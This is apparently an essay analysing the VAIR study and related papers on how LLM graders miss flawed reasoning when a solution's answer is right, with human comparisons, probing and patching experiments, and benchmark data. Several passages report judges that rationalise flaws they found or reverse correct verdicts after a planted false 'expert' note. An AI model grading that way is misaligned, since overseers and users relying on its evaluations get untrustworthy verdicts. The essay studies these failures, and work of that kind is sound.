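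The long prompt, given to the closed models, includes an example of shuffled steps with a grade of 1, but for missing steps it has only general warnings about logical gaps and leaps. Sun and colleagues write that the models failed on both flaws despite examples, which is true only of shuffling. The short prompt, given to the open models, has an explicit rule against gaps but doesn't mention the order of steps. Unclear instructions could therefore explain why the open models passed shuffled solutions, or why the closed models passed solutions with a step missing. They are a poor explanation for the closed models that passed shuffled solutions after seeing one marked down, or for the open models that passed gaps despite the rule.

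The good results on circular reasoning are harder to interpret than they look. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* classes circular arguments as deductively valid, because a conclusion follows from itself. Their fault is that they give no independent reason to believe the conclusion. The paper also describes them as difficult to recognise, since a technically valid argument can seem convincing. It would be surprising if a small model like Qwen3-4B detected this subtle fault so much more easily than a missing subtraction.

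The jargon is a likely explanation. A solution to a school problem about toy trucks doesn't normally mention an ontological structure or a law of categorical consistency, and a grader could mark it down as nonsense without noticing that it is circular. The style-matched control can't rule this out, because it covers only solutions with wrong answers. Researchers would need circular solutions in the plain style of the originals to find out whether models detect circularity itself.

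### How people compared

Sun and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to 195 people in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The participants had at least a secondary education, and their median age was 38. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three from each set, with the same rubric and examples as the models. No one saw the same underlying problem twice. Half solved first, and the rest graded first. All could use a calculator but not AI, and earned $10 plus 10 cents for every correct response.

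| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% |
| Grading sound solutions with right answers | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed solutions with wrong answers | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed solutions with right answers | 74.5% |

For people, the gap between solving problems and grading flawed solutions is 6.3 points, far smaller than for the models. People spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving the problems. Sun and colleagues take the extra length as a sign that the models found grading difficult, though the prompt also asked for a step-by-step evaluation and a justification, which make the output longer.

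People did poorly on missing steps, with accuracy close to 50%, and this lowered their average. If the four flaws were about equally common in the human test, people averaged about 83% on the other three, which is as good as their grading of sound solutions. Missing steps would then account for nearly all of the gap between their accuracy on sound and flawed solutions.

People marked down only 17% of the sound solutions, so a missing step made them roughly three times as likely to take off a mark. Their score near 50% therefore doesn't mean they were guessing. It looks more as though some people noticed the gap and objected to it, while others either missed it or didn't mind.

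Comparing people with models is difficult because the human test used only GSM8K problems, while the models' overall scores include the harder MATH items. o1 marked down about 252 of the 1,001 flawed solutions. Even if all of these were among the 479 GSM8K items, its accuracy there would be 53%, well below the human figure of 74.5%. GPT 5's overall score is consistent with matching people on GSM8K and catching only 31% of the flaws in MATH problems. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than people even with the harder problems included. The claim that people outperform most of the models is therefore less certain than the overall scores suggest, because several mid-scoring models could beat people on the same items.

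People's own mistakes also raised their scores. A person who gets a problem wrong will probably mark down a solution with a different answer, and VAIR counts this as detecting the flaw. Someone who got 19% of the problems wrong and checked only answers could score about 19% this way. A model that solves at least 94.7% of the problems would get no more than about 5%. People scored far above 19%, so they were clearly reading the arguments, but the gap between people and models doesn't measure only how well they read.

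The gap between problem-solving and grading accuracy also depends heavily on how well the grader solves problems. Claude Fable 5 has a gap of at least 11 points because it solves nearly every problem, yet it graded a higher share of the flawed solutions correctly than people did. When choosing a grader, its accuracy on flawed and sound solutions matters more than the gap.

### Are people better at evaluating than producing arguments?

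Sun and colleagues relate their result to work in psychology by researchers such as Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people evaluate reasons better than they produce them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) report a well-known experiment behind this view in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. More than half of those who believed it was someone else's rejected it, and they did so more often when the answer was wrong. Trouche and colleagues concluded that people are better at telling good arguments from bad ones when the arguments aren't their own.

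According to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, the analysis left out about half of the volunteers because they noticed the trick. Those volunteers tended to have done well on the logic problems. The remaining participants may simply have paid less attention, both when they wrote their arguments and when they read them.

The experiment also differs from VAIR because it compares how people treat their own arguments with how they treat other people's, whereas every grader in VAIR sees someone else's solution. In VAIR, people graded the two control sets about as well as they solved problems, and graded the flawed solutions with right answers somewhat worse. VAIR therefore provides no evidence that people are better at evaluating mathematics than at producing it. It supports the weaker claim that the two abilities are closer in people than in many models.

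*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the GSM8K and MATH portions of ProcessBench. Each model assessed solutions much better when it could solve the problem itself, but both were still much better at solving than at assessing. ProcessBench requires a model to locate the earliest error, which is harder than taking off a mark, and not all of its solutions reach the right answer. The result is still useful independent evidence that a model can solve a problem and fail to diagnose the error in someone else's attempt.

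### A fallacy or a matter of presentation?

How serious the VAIR results are depends largely on whether a shuffled or missing step counts as an error of reasoning. In one shuffled item, Jake is watching a 52-hour show over five days. The solution first adds 22 and 11 hours to get 33, subtracts this from 52, and gives 19 hours for Friday. The steps showing where the 22 and the 11 came from appear only afterwards. GPT-5.4 recalculated every number, called the order "not ideal" and awarded full marks.

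A mathematician could defend that grade. Every statement in the solution is true, nothing is missing, and a reader can easily put the steps in order. Writers often state a result before they justify it. But the grading prompt contains a very similar solution with a grade of 1, so GPT-5.4 did not apply the standard it was given. This is a fault in a grader, though it is closer to a failure to follow instructions than to a failure of logic.

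The cyclist's solution with the missing subtraction is less defensible, because "40 miles remain, so the stops are 25 miles apart" doesn't follow as written. DeepSeek R1 identified that the student never mentioned the last 15 miles, but it inferred that the student had subtracted them mentally, classed the omission as minor and gave a 3. Even if the omission was minor, the grade should have been 2, the rubric's grade for minor errors. Because the model had already detected the gap, a prompt that only told it to look harder might not have helped.

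Many human teachers would also excuse a missing step, judging by the participants' near-even split on such flaws. Sun and colleagues call VAIR's flaws trivial, meaning easy to see, which is hard to reconcile with people penalising missing steps only about half the time. They checked the items themselves and did not report whether independent markers agreed that each deletion left an invalid argument. A reasonable marker might accept some of the 228 items as brief but valid solutions.

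A detailed marking scheme can settle whether a missing step counts as an error by assigning points to particular steps. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares LLM judges with human graders on real students' work, describes a geometry solution that reached the correct area but skipped several things the rubric required, including the rejection of an impossible case and the algebra for the side lengths. Gemini inferred the missing algebra from the correct result and gave full credit, while the human grader marked only what was on the page. This is a single case, but the omissions were the student's own, and the rubric already counted them as errors.

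Models may fill gaps so readily because they can work past a missing step without much trouble. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted different faults into partial chains of thought and had 13 models finish the problems. Skipped steps reduced small models' accuracy by about 10%, whereas arithmetic errors reduced it by 50% to 60%. Filling gaps is useful when solving a problem, but it could lead a grader to credit the student with work that the grader did. The experiment doesn't test grading, so this connection is only a reasonable guess.

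### An ordinary false step

Planting a false statement instead of a gap avoids the argument about presentation. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) does this with simple linear equations, such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The flawed solution to this equation correctly reaches 2x + 7 = −5, then writes 2x = −10 instead of 2x = −12, but still gives the right answer, x = −6. The grader must say whether the answer is right, whether every step is valid, and where the first error is.

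GPT-oss-20B, one of the open models that Sun and colleagues tested, rejected 98.3% of these flawed solutions and accepted 98.3% of the sound ones. On VAIR, it caught fewer than half of the missing steps and fewer than a quarter of the shuffled solutions. So a correct answer doesn't stop this model from detecting a plain algebraic mistake, at least in an easy problem. The last line also contradicts the one before it, since 2x = −10 gives x = −5, so the grader has two chances to detect an error. Asking about the answer and the steps separately may also help keep one judgment from influencing the other.

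This success depended on the solutions having a familiar layout. Mazdarani and Toxtli also wrote solutions that take valid but unusual detours, such as doubling both sides of the equation before simplifying. GPT-oss-20B no longer distinguished sound solutions in this form from flawed ones with right answers, rejecting 75.6% of the sound solutions and 72.0% of the flawed ones. Qwen3-14B did no better, rejecting 83.9% and 73.9% respectively.

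VAIR can't show how often the models reject a student's sound solution because it uses an unusual method, since all its sound solutions are the reference solutions that came with the problems. The nine models rejected fewer than one in ten of those, but they might reject a much larger share of unusual ones.

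## How a correct answer influences the grader's verdict

VAIR's scores show that many graders give full marks to flawed solutions with the expected answer, but not why. A grader could rely on the answer and pay little attention to the steps. It could also read every step but not penalize a missing or misplaced one, and would then be equally lenient if the answer were wrong. Sun and colleagues think the correct answer causes the leniency, an effect they call answer confirmation bias. To support this, they classified what graders write while grading, looked for signs of the flaw inside the models, and altered the models' internal record of the answer to see whether the verdict changed.

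### What graders write before the verdict

Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read the graders' chains of thought and attach two labels to each. (Some companies publish only a summary of the chain of thought, and for their models Haiku read the summary.)

One label describes how the grader worked. It may solve the problem itself and compare answers ("independent solving") or go through the student's lines in order ("step tracing"). The other label describes how the grader treated the flaw. It may miss the flaw completely ("blind endorsement"), notice something odd but excuse it ("forced rationalization"), or identify the flaw and penalise it ("strict rejection").

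In one example of rationalising, GPT-oss-20B graded a circular solution to a problem about firefighters who want to raise $6,300 and have collected $2,100 in three hours. At $700 an hour, they need nine hours in total. The solution never calculates the hourly rate and instead derives the nine hours from a "Principle of Constant Proportionality". GPT-oss-20B identified the missing calculation but passed the solution, despite the prompt's explicit rule against gaps. It wrote that the solution fell short of full marks for clarity and rigour but still met the correctness criterion.

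GPT-oss-20B's verdict is good evidence that a right answer can outweigh a flaw the grader has found, because the grader gives the right answer as its reason. The verdict is less clearly a rationalisation than DeepSeek R1's, since GPT-oss-20B admitted the gap and ignored its instructions, whereas DeepSeek R1 invented a mental subtraction to excuse the missing step in the cyclist problem.

When grading flawed solutions, graders often solved the problem themselves, then overlooked the flaw or excused it. They excused flaws only when the answer was correct.

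The reliability of these patterns depends on Haiku's labels. Sun and colleagues labelled 100 of the texts by hand and agreed with Haiku on the working method in 73% of cases and on the treatment of the flaw in 75%. Neither figure is very high, since always choosing "step tracing" for the method would have matched the researchers' labels 62% of the time, and always choosing "strict rejection" for the flaw would have matched 65%. Haiku also labelled 47 texts as independent solving, compared with the researchers' 38, so it overcounts the behaviour that the theory predicts.

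Another problem is that Haiku's instructions define independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answers and then glossing over the student's steps. A careful grader that solves the problem first and then examines every step fits neither of the two working methods. The link between solving first and missing the flaw therefore comes partly from how the label is defined. The instructions also say that the solution contains a deliberate flaw, so a grader that reasonably accepts a terse solution will look to Haiku as if it is blind to the flaw or making excuses for it.

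Earlier work on different material did find similar behavior. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports that weak critics tended to answer the question themselves instead of evaluating the response. Two reasoning models, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, often assumed a solution was correct without checking it thoroughly.

A chain of thought may also leave out what decided the verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels that presented an answer as new made judges more likely to choose it, but the judges often didn't mention the label in their written reasons. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is why they also examined the models' internal states.

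### Reading a model's internal state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A token's hidden state can carry information about all the text before it, so the hidden state at the end of a solution may indicate what information the model has extracted from the whole argument.

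A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read such information. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(sound) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers set w and b using examples with known labels, then test the probe on new examples. The language model doesn't change. If the probe does well, the hidden state contains something that correlates with the label, though not necessarily what the researchers had in mind.

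Probing requires access to a model's internals, so Sun and colleagues used open-weight models, mainly GPT-oss-20B. They took the hidden state at the last token of each solution, before the grader had written anything, and trained the probe to predict from it whether the reasoning was sound. They divided the solutions, all of which had correct answers, into three groups.

| Group | Reasoning | Grader's verdict |
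|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | Correct |
| B | Flawed | Correct |
| C | Flawed | Incorrect |

Group B contains the solutions that fooled the grader. The researchers trained the probe only on groups A and C. At layer 18 of GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified about 89% of new solutions from those two groups, but it classified fewer than half of the flawed solutions in group B as flawed.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes at ten points in the chain of thought to track changes as the model grades. The estimated probability that the reasoning was sound stayed near 1 for group A and near 0 for group C. For group B, it began at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. They conclude that the right answer gradually overrides the model's representation of the flawed reasoning.

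### Validity or the coming verdict?

This conclusion is doubtful because every sound solution in groups A and C passed and every flawed one failed. A probe that predicts the grader's verdict would therefore do just as well in training as one that detects bad reasoning. Only group B can distinguish the two, because a probe that detects bad reasoning should call that group's solutions flawed, while one that predicts the verdict should call them sound. The probe called more than half of them sound, which suggests that it predicts the verdict.

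This would mean the verdict is partly settled before the grader starts writing, which is quite plausible. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues used a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had produced any reasoning. When they pushed the hidden state towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easy exam questions, a model's final answer can be read from its internals well before the written reasoning reveals it. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used a judge's hidden states before the verdict to predict whether the judge would change its choice when the two answers swapped places.

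The drift during grading is even weaker evidence. Group B is defined as the flawed solutions that the grader goes on to pass, so a probe that follows the verdict has to end near "sound" for this group, whatever the grader's reason for passing them. The curve could look the same if the grader had passed them all because of their layout.

The readings near the end have a further problem, because the hidden state just before a word has to contain whatever the model needs to write that word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) probed models reasoning about puzzles with several possible answers, using the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate. With Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the candidate about to appear in 96.6% of cases but the eventual answer in only 22.1%, when guessing would give 18.6%. With another model, another task and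 a different kind of probe, the eventual answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Still, a late reading of "sound" in VAIR may only show that GPT-oss-20B is about to write "Correct".

The groups also contain different mixes of flaws. GPT-oss-20B caught most of the circular solutions and missed most of the shuffled ones. If its catch rates hold for the whole collection, circular solutions make up about 42% of group C and 4% of group B, while shuffled solutions make up 10% of group C and 46% of group B. A probe trained on group C could do well largely by recognising academic padding and invented principles. It would then be unlikely to flag a plainly written solution whose steps are in the wrong order. That could explain much of its failure on group B, even if the correct answers had no corrupting effect.

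### A probe trained on all three groups

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on all three groups. With group B in the training data, the probe could no longer succeed just by predicting the verdict. In GPT-oss-20B, its accuracy on group B stayed near chance, and they concluded that a linear probe cannot separate the flawed solutions the model accepted from sound ones.

Their own breakdown by flaw is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. It compares the share of flawed solutions each model's verdicts caught with the share the probe caught.

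| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: verdict | Probe | Qwen3-4B: verdict | Probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.0% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 13.7% | 65.5% | 37.5% | 70.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 17.2% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

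GPT-oss-20B's probe caught 84.0% of the shuffled solutions, while its verdicts caught only 22.8%. Even if the probe caught every solution that the verdicts caught, it must also have caught 79% of those that fooled the grader. The solutions that fooled the grader can therefore be distinguished from sound ones.

The two results may still be compatible. The same calculation for all four flaws gives a minimum of about 47% for group B as a whole, so the group's average could be near chance. That average would combine a high score on shuffled steps with much lower scores on other flaws.

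The probe trained on all three groups partly answers the objection. It can't be reading only the verdict, because it catches so many flaws that the verdict misses. For shuffled solutions, the model has information about the order of the steps that its verdict doesn't reflect. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model detects the disorder internally and goes wrong later. Their main text instead says that the right answer corrupts the internal representation itself.

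The probe may also be using something simpler than validity. A shuffled solution often has an early step just before the final answer. In the solution about Jake's 52-hour show, for example, that step gives the hours he watched on Wednesday. A probe could learn to recognize such endings, in which case the model would represent the order of the steps but not that the order is a flaw. The breakdown also doesn't report how many sound solutions the probe rejects, and a probe that tends to label solutions "flawed" would look more accurate than it is. On missing premises, at least, the probe does about as well as the verdicts, so the models seem not to represent that flaw at all.

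Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse: a probe can find some information in a judge, changing the judge's internals changes its verdict, and the judge used the information when it decided. They provide evidence for the first two but not the third.

The gap between a judge's internals and its verdicts can be large. On a set of paired answers where the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes of the same judges' internals reached 84.6%. Much of the probes' accuracy came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on scrambled labels.

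But the gap doesn't appear on every task. On two tasks where a judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as the graders in VAIR do, probes gave no advantage. On JudgeBench, whose pairs mostly differ in their final result, the probes scored 54.8%, and the verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, scored 54.5%. So we can't assume that a judge has generally detected a flaw that it lets through.

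### Changing the answer inside the model

Probes can only find associations. To test whether the answer actually affects the verdict, Sun and colleagues used a technique called causal patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during a run. They applied it to flawed solutions that had fooled the grader, in the following steps:

1. Take a solution whose answer is a whole number N, such as 20.
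2. Make a copy in which the answer is N + 1, here 21, and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the model on the copy and save its hidden states at the answer.
4. Run the model on the original, overwrite its hidden states at the answer with the saved ones, and let it grade.

The argument is identical in both versions, so any difference in the verdict must come from the changed answer. The researchers overwrote either all layers at once or only the layer where their probe was most accurate. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed from correct to incorrect.

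| Model | All layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.6% | 14.2% |

In a separate breakdown by flaw, the much larger Qwen3-235B changed between 40.0% and 46.2% of its verdicts.

Patching the answer's hidden states in every layer amounts to retyping the answer, because the rest of the run has access to the answer only through those states. In effect, these models reject a flawed solution in roughly half of cases or more if it ends in 21 instead of 20. Patching one layer shows more about where the answer influences the verdict, but the change for GPT-oss-20B is then modest.

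The experiment proves that the answer influences the verdict, but not that this influence is a bias, because a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution. A perfect grader would also reject a solution that ends in 21 when the answer is 20. The experiment would show that the right answer had concealed the flaw only if the patched grader started flagging the flaw.

In one published example, GPT-oss-20B graded a circular solution to the problem of simplifying 7a³(3a² − a) − 8a(2a − 4). The solution invokes an "Axiom of Distributional Necessity" without multiplying anything out. The grader at first called the explanation verbose but essentially correct. When the first term of the answer was changed from 21a⁵ to 22a⁵, the grader worked out the expression, found that the coefficient should be 21, and rejected the solution for that reason, still without objecting to the circular argument.

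Sun and colleagues label this response strict rejection, a category meant for graders that clearly spotted the flaw. They report that after patching, strict rejections rose from near zero, blind endorsements fell sharply, and more graders traced the steps. If many of those rejections resemble this one, the graders did not get better at evaluating reasoning. Counting how many patched graders name the planted flaw would be far more informative.

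The new answer can also contradict the solution's working. Jake's solution calculates 52 − 33 = 19 hours for Friday, so if the last line is changed to 20, a grader can reject the solution without solving the problem or noticing that the steps are out of order.

The unchanged verdicts are also a problem for the theory. A grader that accepts a solution because its answer matches the expected one should reject nearly every solution that ends in N + 1, but GPT-oss-20B still passed more than 40% of them. One was the firefighters solution, with its answer changed from nine hours to ten. The grader again judged the explanation unclear but the answer correct. The body of the solution still mentions nine hours, so the grader may have relied on that or may never have checked the answer. General leniency would explain this verdict better than answer confirmation does.

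Sun and colleagues also compared the four flaws. Patching changed 40% to 67% of verdicts, depending on the flaw. They found no statistically significant differences and infer that the answer matters equally for all four, but the test was too weak to support this. At the catch rate in the table above, GPT-oss-20B would have accepted only about 16 of the 256 circular solutions, and some of those may not have had whole-number answers.

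When a solution is missing a step, it isn't clearly irrational to let the answer influence the grade. The student who solved the cyclist problem almost certainly did the unwritten subtraction, because there is no other obvious way to get 25 miles. The right answer is therefore evidence of the missing step, and a teacher who wants to know what the student understands could reasonably use it. The graders in VAIR, though, were told to grade the reasoning on the page, so this inference explains their lenience but doesn't justify it. The inference doesn't apply to the circular solutions, where a right answer is no evidence that the invented principles mean anything.

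Answer confirmation bias is therefore a reasonable explanation for some of the failures, and the firefighters' solution is a clear case of it before patching. The experiments don't establish how many of the missed flaws it accounts for. (Sun and colleagues suspect that training models on right answers causes it, but they did not test this.)

### Judges that overrule their own findings

GPT-oss-20B passed the firefighters' solution even though it had found the gap. Stronger judges do something similar when they receive a false hint about the verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another model completed a task. The researchers added a note to the judge's instructions giving the conclusion of a domain expert who had supposedly already reviewed the work. This conclusion was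 always the opposite of the judge's own earlier verdict.

In one case, the task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but then deferred to the supposed expert and marked the work as failed. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the notes led the judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues had three models classify these reversals by majority vote, comparing each judge's investigation with and without the note. In 67% of the reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated much as it had without the note, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then ruled the other way. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early. Opus 4.7 was one of the three classifiers and also broke ties, so it partly classified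 its own mistakes.

The pressure here comes from an outside authority, whereas a grader in VAIR can work out the expected answer itself. On four of the five sets of tasks, the notes were also more likely to make judges condemn good work than approve bad work. So this is not a direct test of answer confirmation. It does show that even capable judges can find the right evidence and fail to act on it, so a prompt to look more carefully may not be enough. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews worked better, cutting Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%.

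An explanation can also change when the verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) define rationalisation bias as a judge giving plausible reasons that don't reflect what decided its verdict. They had five small open-weight judges compare pairs of summaries. In most pairs, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. They labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older extraction program, then swapped the labels.

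The paper reports that explanations changed substantially under false labels even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to believe, because by the paper's formula 0.5 means that two texts have nothing in common, and anything higher would make them close to opposites. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed. A separate measure of whether the explanation favoured the labelled summary reached about 0.43 for Mistral-7B and 0.10 or less for three of the other models. Since an explanation with no connection to the labels could score around 0.5 by chance, this is weak evidence that the labels shaped the judges' reasons.

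Judges first saw false labels and then the true ones. When they gave a verdict directly, they changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Asking them to first consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference. They changed it in 5% to 22% of cases when they had to write notes quoting the texts, could not edit the notes afterwards, and had to base their scores only on those notes.

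Part of that improvement comes from ties. Without labels, judges using locked notes called 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs a tie, while judges giving direct verdicts almost never did. A judge that calls a tie has no preference to maintain when the labels change, though a tie is also the right verdict for these pairs. Tapwal and colleagues tested the method only on summaries, where a judge can quote the sentence it objects to, which it can't do when a proof or calculation is missing a step.

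## Right answers with unsound solutions, and what they do to benchmark scores

Sun and colleagues built VAIR so that every flawed solution in it has the expected answer. An ordinary benchmark contains such solutions only when the tested models happen to write them. How much a lenient grader distorts the benchmark's scores therefore depends on how often models reach right answers by bad reasoning on their own.

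### Olympiad solutions read by experts

Guo and colleagues built their collection, MathOlympiadEval, from 204 competition problems. Of these, 86 come from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, 62 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 56 from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset Nvidia published for training models. The solutions come from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct.

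The expert annotators had the official solutions and assigned each flawed solution a main error type. Guessing accounted for 34.1% of these errors and a broad category of logical fallacies for 59.8%. The rest were circular arguments, mishandled inequalities and miscalculations.

Of the 204 problems, 146 ask for an answer rather than a proof.

| Source | Problems with an answer | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
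|---|---|---|---|
| China, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

A benchmark that checked only answers would score these models at 80.1%. One that also required sound reasoning would score them at 39.7%.

In a typical guess, the problem asks for which n the product (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) is a perfect square. The solution checks n from 0 to 6, looks at a few common factors for larger n, and concludes that only n = 0 works. This is correct, but nothing in the solution rules out n = 50. Another problem asks for one value of an unknown function, and the solution assumes without justification that the function is quadratic.

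Some of the labelled flaws are much less serious. In one problem, a station uses one of four passwords each week, never the same one two weeks in a row. Password A is used in week 1, and the task is to find the probability that it is used in week 7. The solution correctly calculates the probability week by week and gets 61/243. It then adds a general formula as a second check, with two sign errors that cancel. This solution is flawed under Guo and colleagues' rule that every step must follow, even though its main argument supports its answer, so 58 is a strict count of the sound solutions.

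Guo and colleagues also write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning contain flawed reasoning, and warn that such data may teach new models bad habits. But their table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with sound reasoning (30 of 52). The reasoning is flawed in the other 42.3% of right answers, and in 26 of all 56 solutions. It is unclear whether the annotators read Nvidia's training solutions, since the paper says DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B generated the solutions for its own collection. The warning is still reasonable with the lower figure.

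### How plain judges graded them

Seven models graded every solution in the collection, reading each one once and answering "correct" or "wrong". Their F1 scores ranged from 52.9% for QwQ-32B to 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with o3-mini at 80.9% and o1 at 74.7%.

An F1 score alone doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. But of the solutions to the 56 OpenMathReasoning problems, 26 are flawed and 30 are sound. Given those totals, for five of the judges, only one pair of counts for flawed solutions accepted and sound solutions rejected fits the published score.

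| Judge | Flawed solutions accepted (of 26) | Sound solutions rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 9 |
| o1-mini | 17 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 19 | 4 |

o1's score implies that it accepted at least 20 of the 26 flawed solutions. That is close to its rate on VAIR, where it gave full marks to about three-quarters of flawed solutions. The two best judges erred the other way, rejecting about a third of the sound solutions.

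The IMO scores are far higher, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97.5%, but they provide little evidence of judging ability. All seven scores are consistent with all 62 IMO solutions being flawed, in which case a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

The prompt may explain some of the leniency. Before reaching a verdict, the judge had to write an analysis "explaining how the proof correctly solves the problem", which assumes that it does. A second prompt added a list of errors to look for. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted only 4 of the flawed OpenMathReasoning solutions instead of 10, but rejected 12 of the sound ones instead of 9. (Guo and colleagues' own remedy, ParaStepVerifier, checks each step separately.)

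### Newer models and the gap

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are old models now. Later measurements suggest that the gap between how often models answer correctly and how often their reasoning is sound has narrowed in the strongest models, though unevenly.

The longest series of comparable scores comes from IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new inequality problems by olympiad medallists. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) turns proof problems into questions with a checkable answer. A model must find the best constant C for which an inequality always holds, or choose the right sign between two expressions. It can often find the answer by trying a few convenient values, such as a = b = c = 1, without proving anything.

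Sheng and colleagues grade each solution with five LLM judges. One checks the answer, and the other four each look for one kind of fault: generalising from a few cases, leaving a logical gap, relying on rounded numbers, or miscalculating. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five. On 80 solutions that people had labelled, the judge of logical gaps was right 96% of the time, but the judge of calculations only 71%. These figures are probably a little high, because the same development set was used to choose the model for each judge. Errors also add up across judges. If each of the four judges that look for faults independently rejected 5% of sound solutions, together they would reject 19%.

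The official leaderboard of IneqMath covers models released up to August 2025.

| Model | Right answers | Passed all five judges | Share of right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
| o3 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 66.0% | 46.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% |

GPT-5 gave only slightly more right answers than o1, but nearly six times as many of its solutions passed. Newer models don't always do better, though. Grok 4 has the most right answers on the leaderboard but ranks 21st overall, mainly because only 14% of its solutions were free of logical gaps. The judges read only the written solution, so a model that reasons at length in private and then writes a short answer would do badly even if its private reasoning was sound.

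Human graders found a similar contrast between models. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when its proofs also had to be correct, while o3 lost almost 30%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that this gap shrinks in the best and largest models, but an earlier study found that it grew with model size.

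In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The models gave 154 right answers, and 24 of those solutions contained a false step. In 22 of the 24, the argument for the answer still held because the model repaired the error, made it on an abandoned path or in a side remark, or reached an answer that didn't depend on it. In the other two, the argument failed. One of these was about whether a violin's resonance frequency falls when the player fits a mute. The model answered that it does because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency happens to fall too.

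That is a failure rate of about 1% among right answers, compared with about 50% in MathOlympiadEval, but the two studies define failure differently. Yeadon and colleagues counted an unproved claim or an omitted derivation as an error only if it was false. Under that rule, the solution that stopped at small values of n might well have passed. The labels are also uncertain, since the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24.

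Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report much less favourable results in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They looked for shortcuts, in which a model replaces the essential step of a problem with a guess, a search or a formula from memory. A panel of three LLM judges checked 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The panel found that 8.2% of the right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on shortcuts, compared with 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1.

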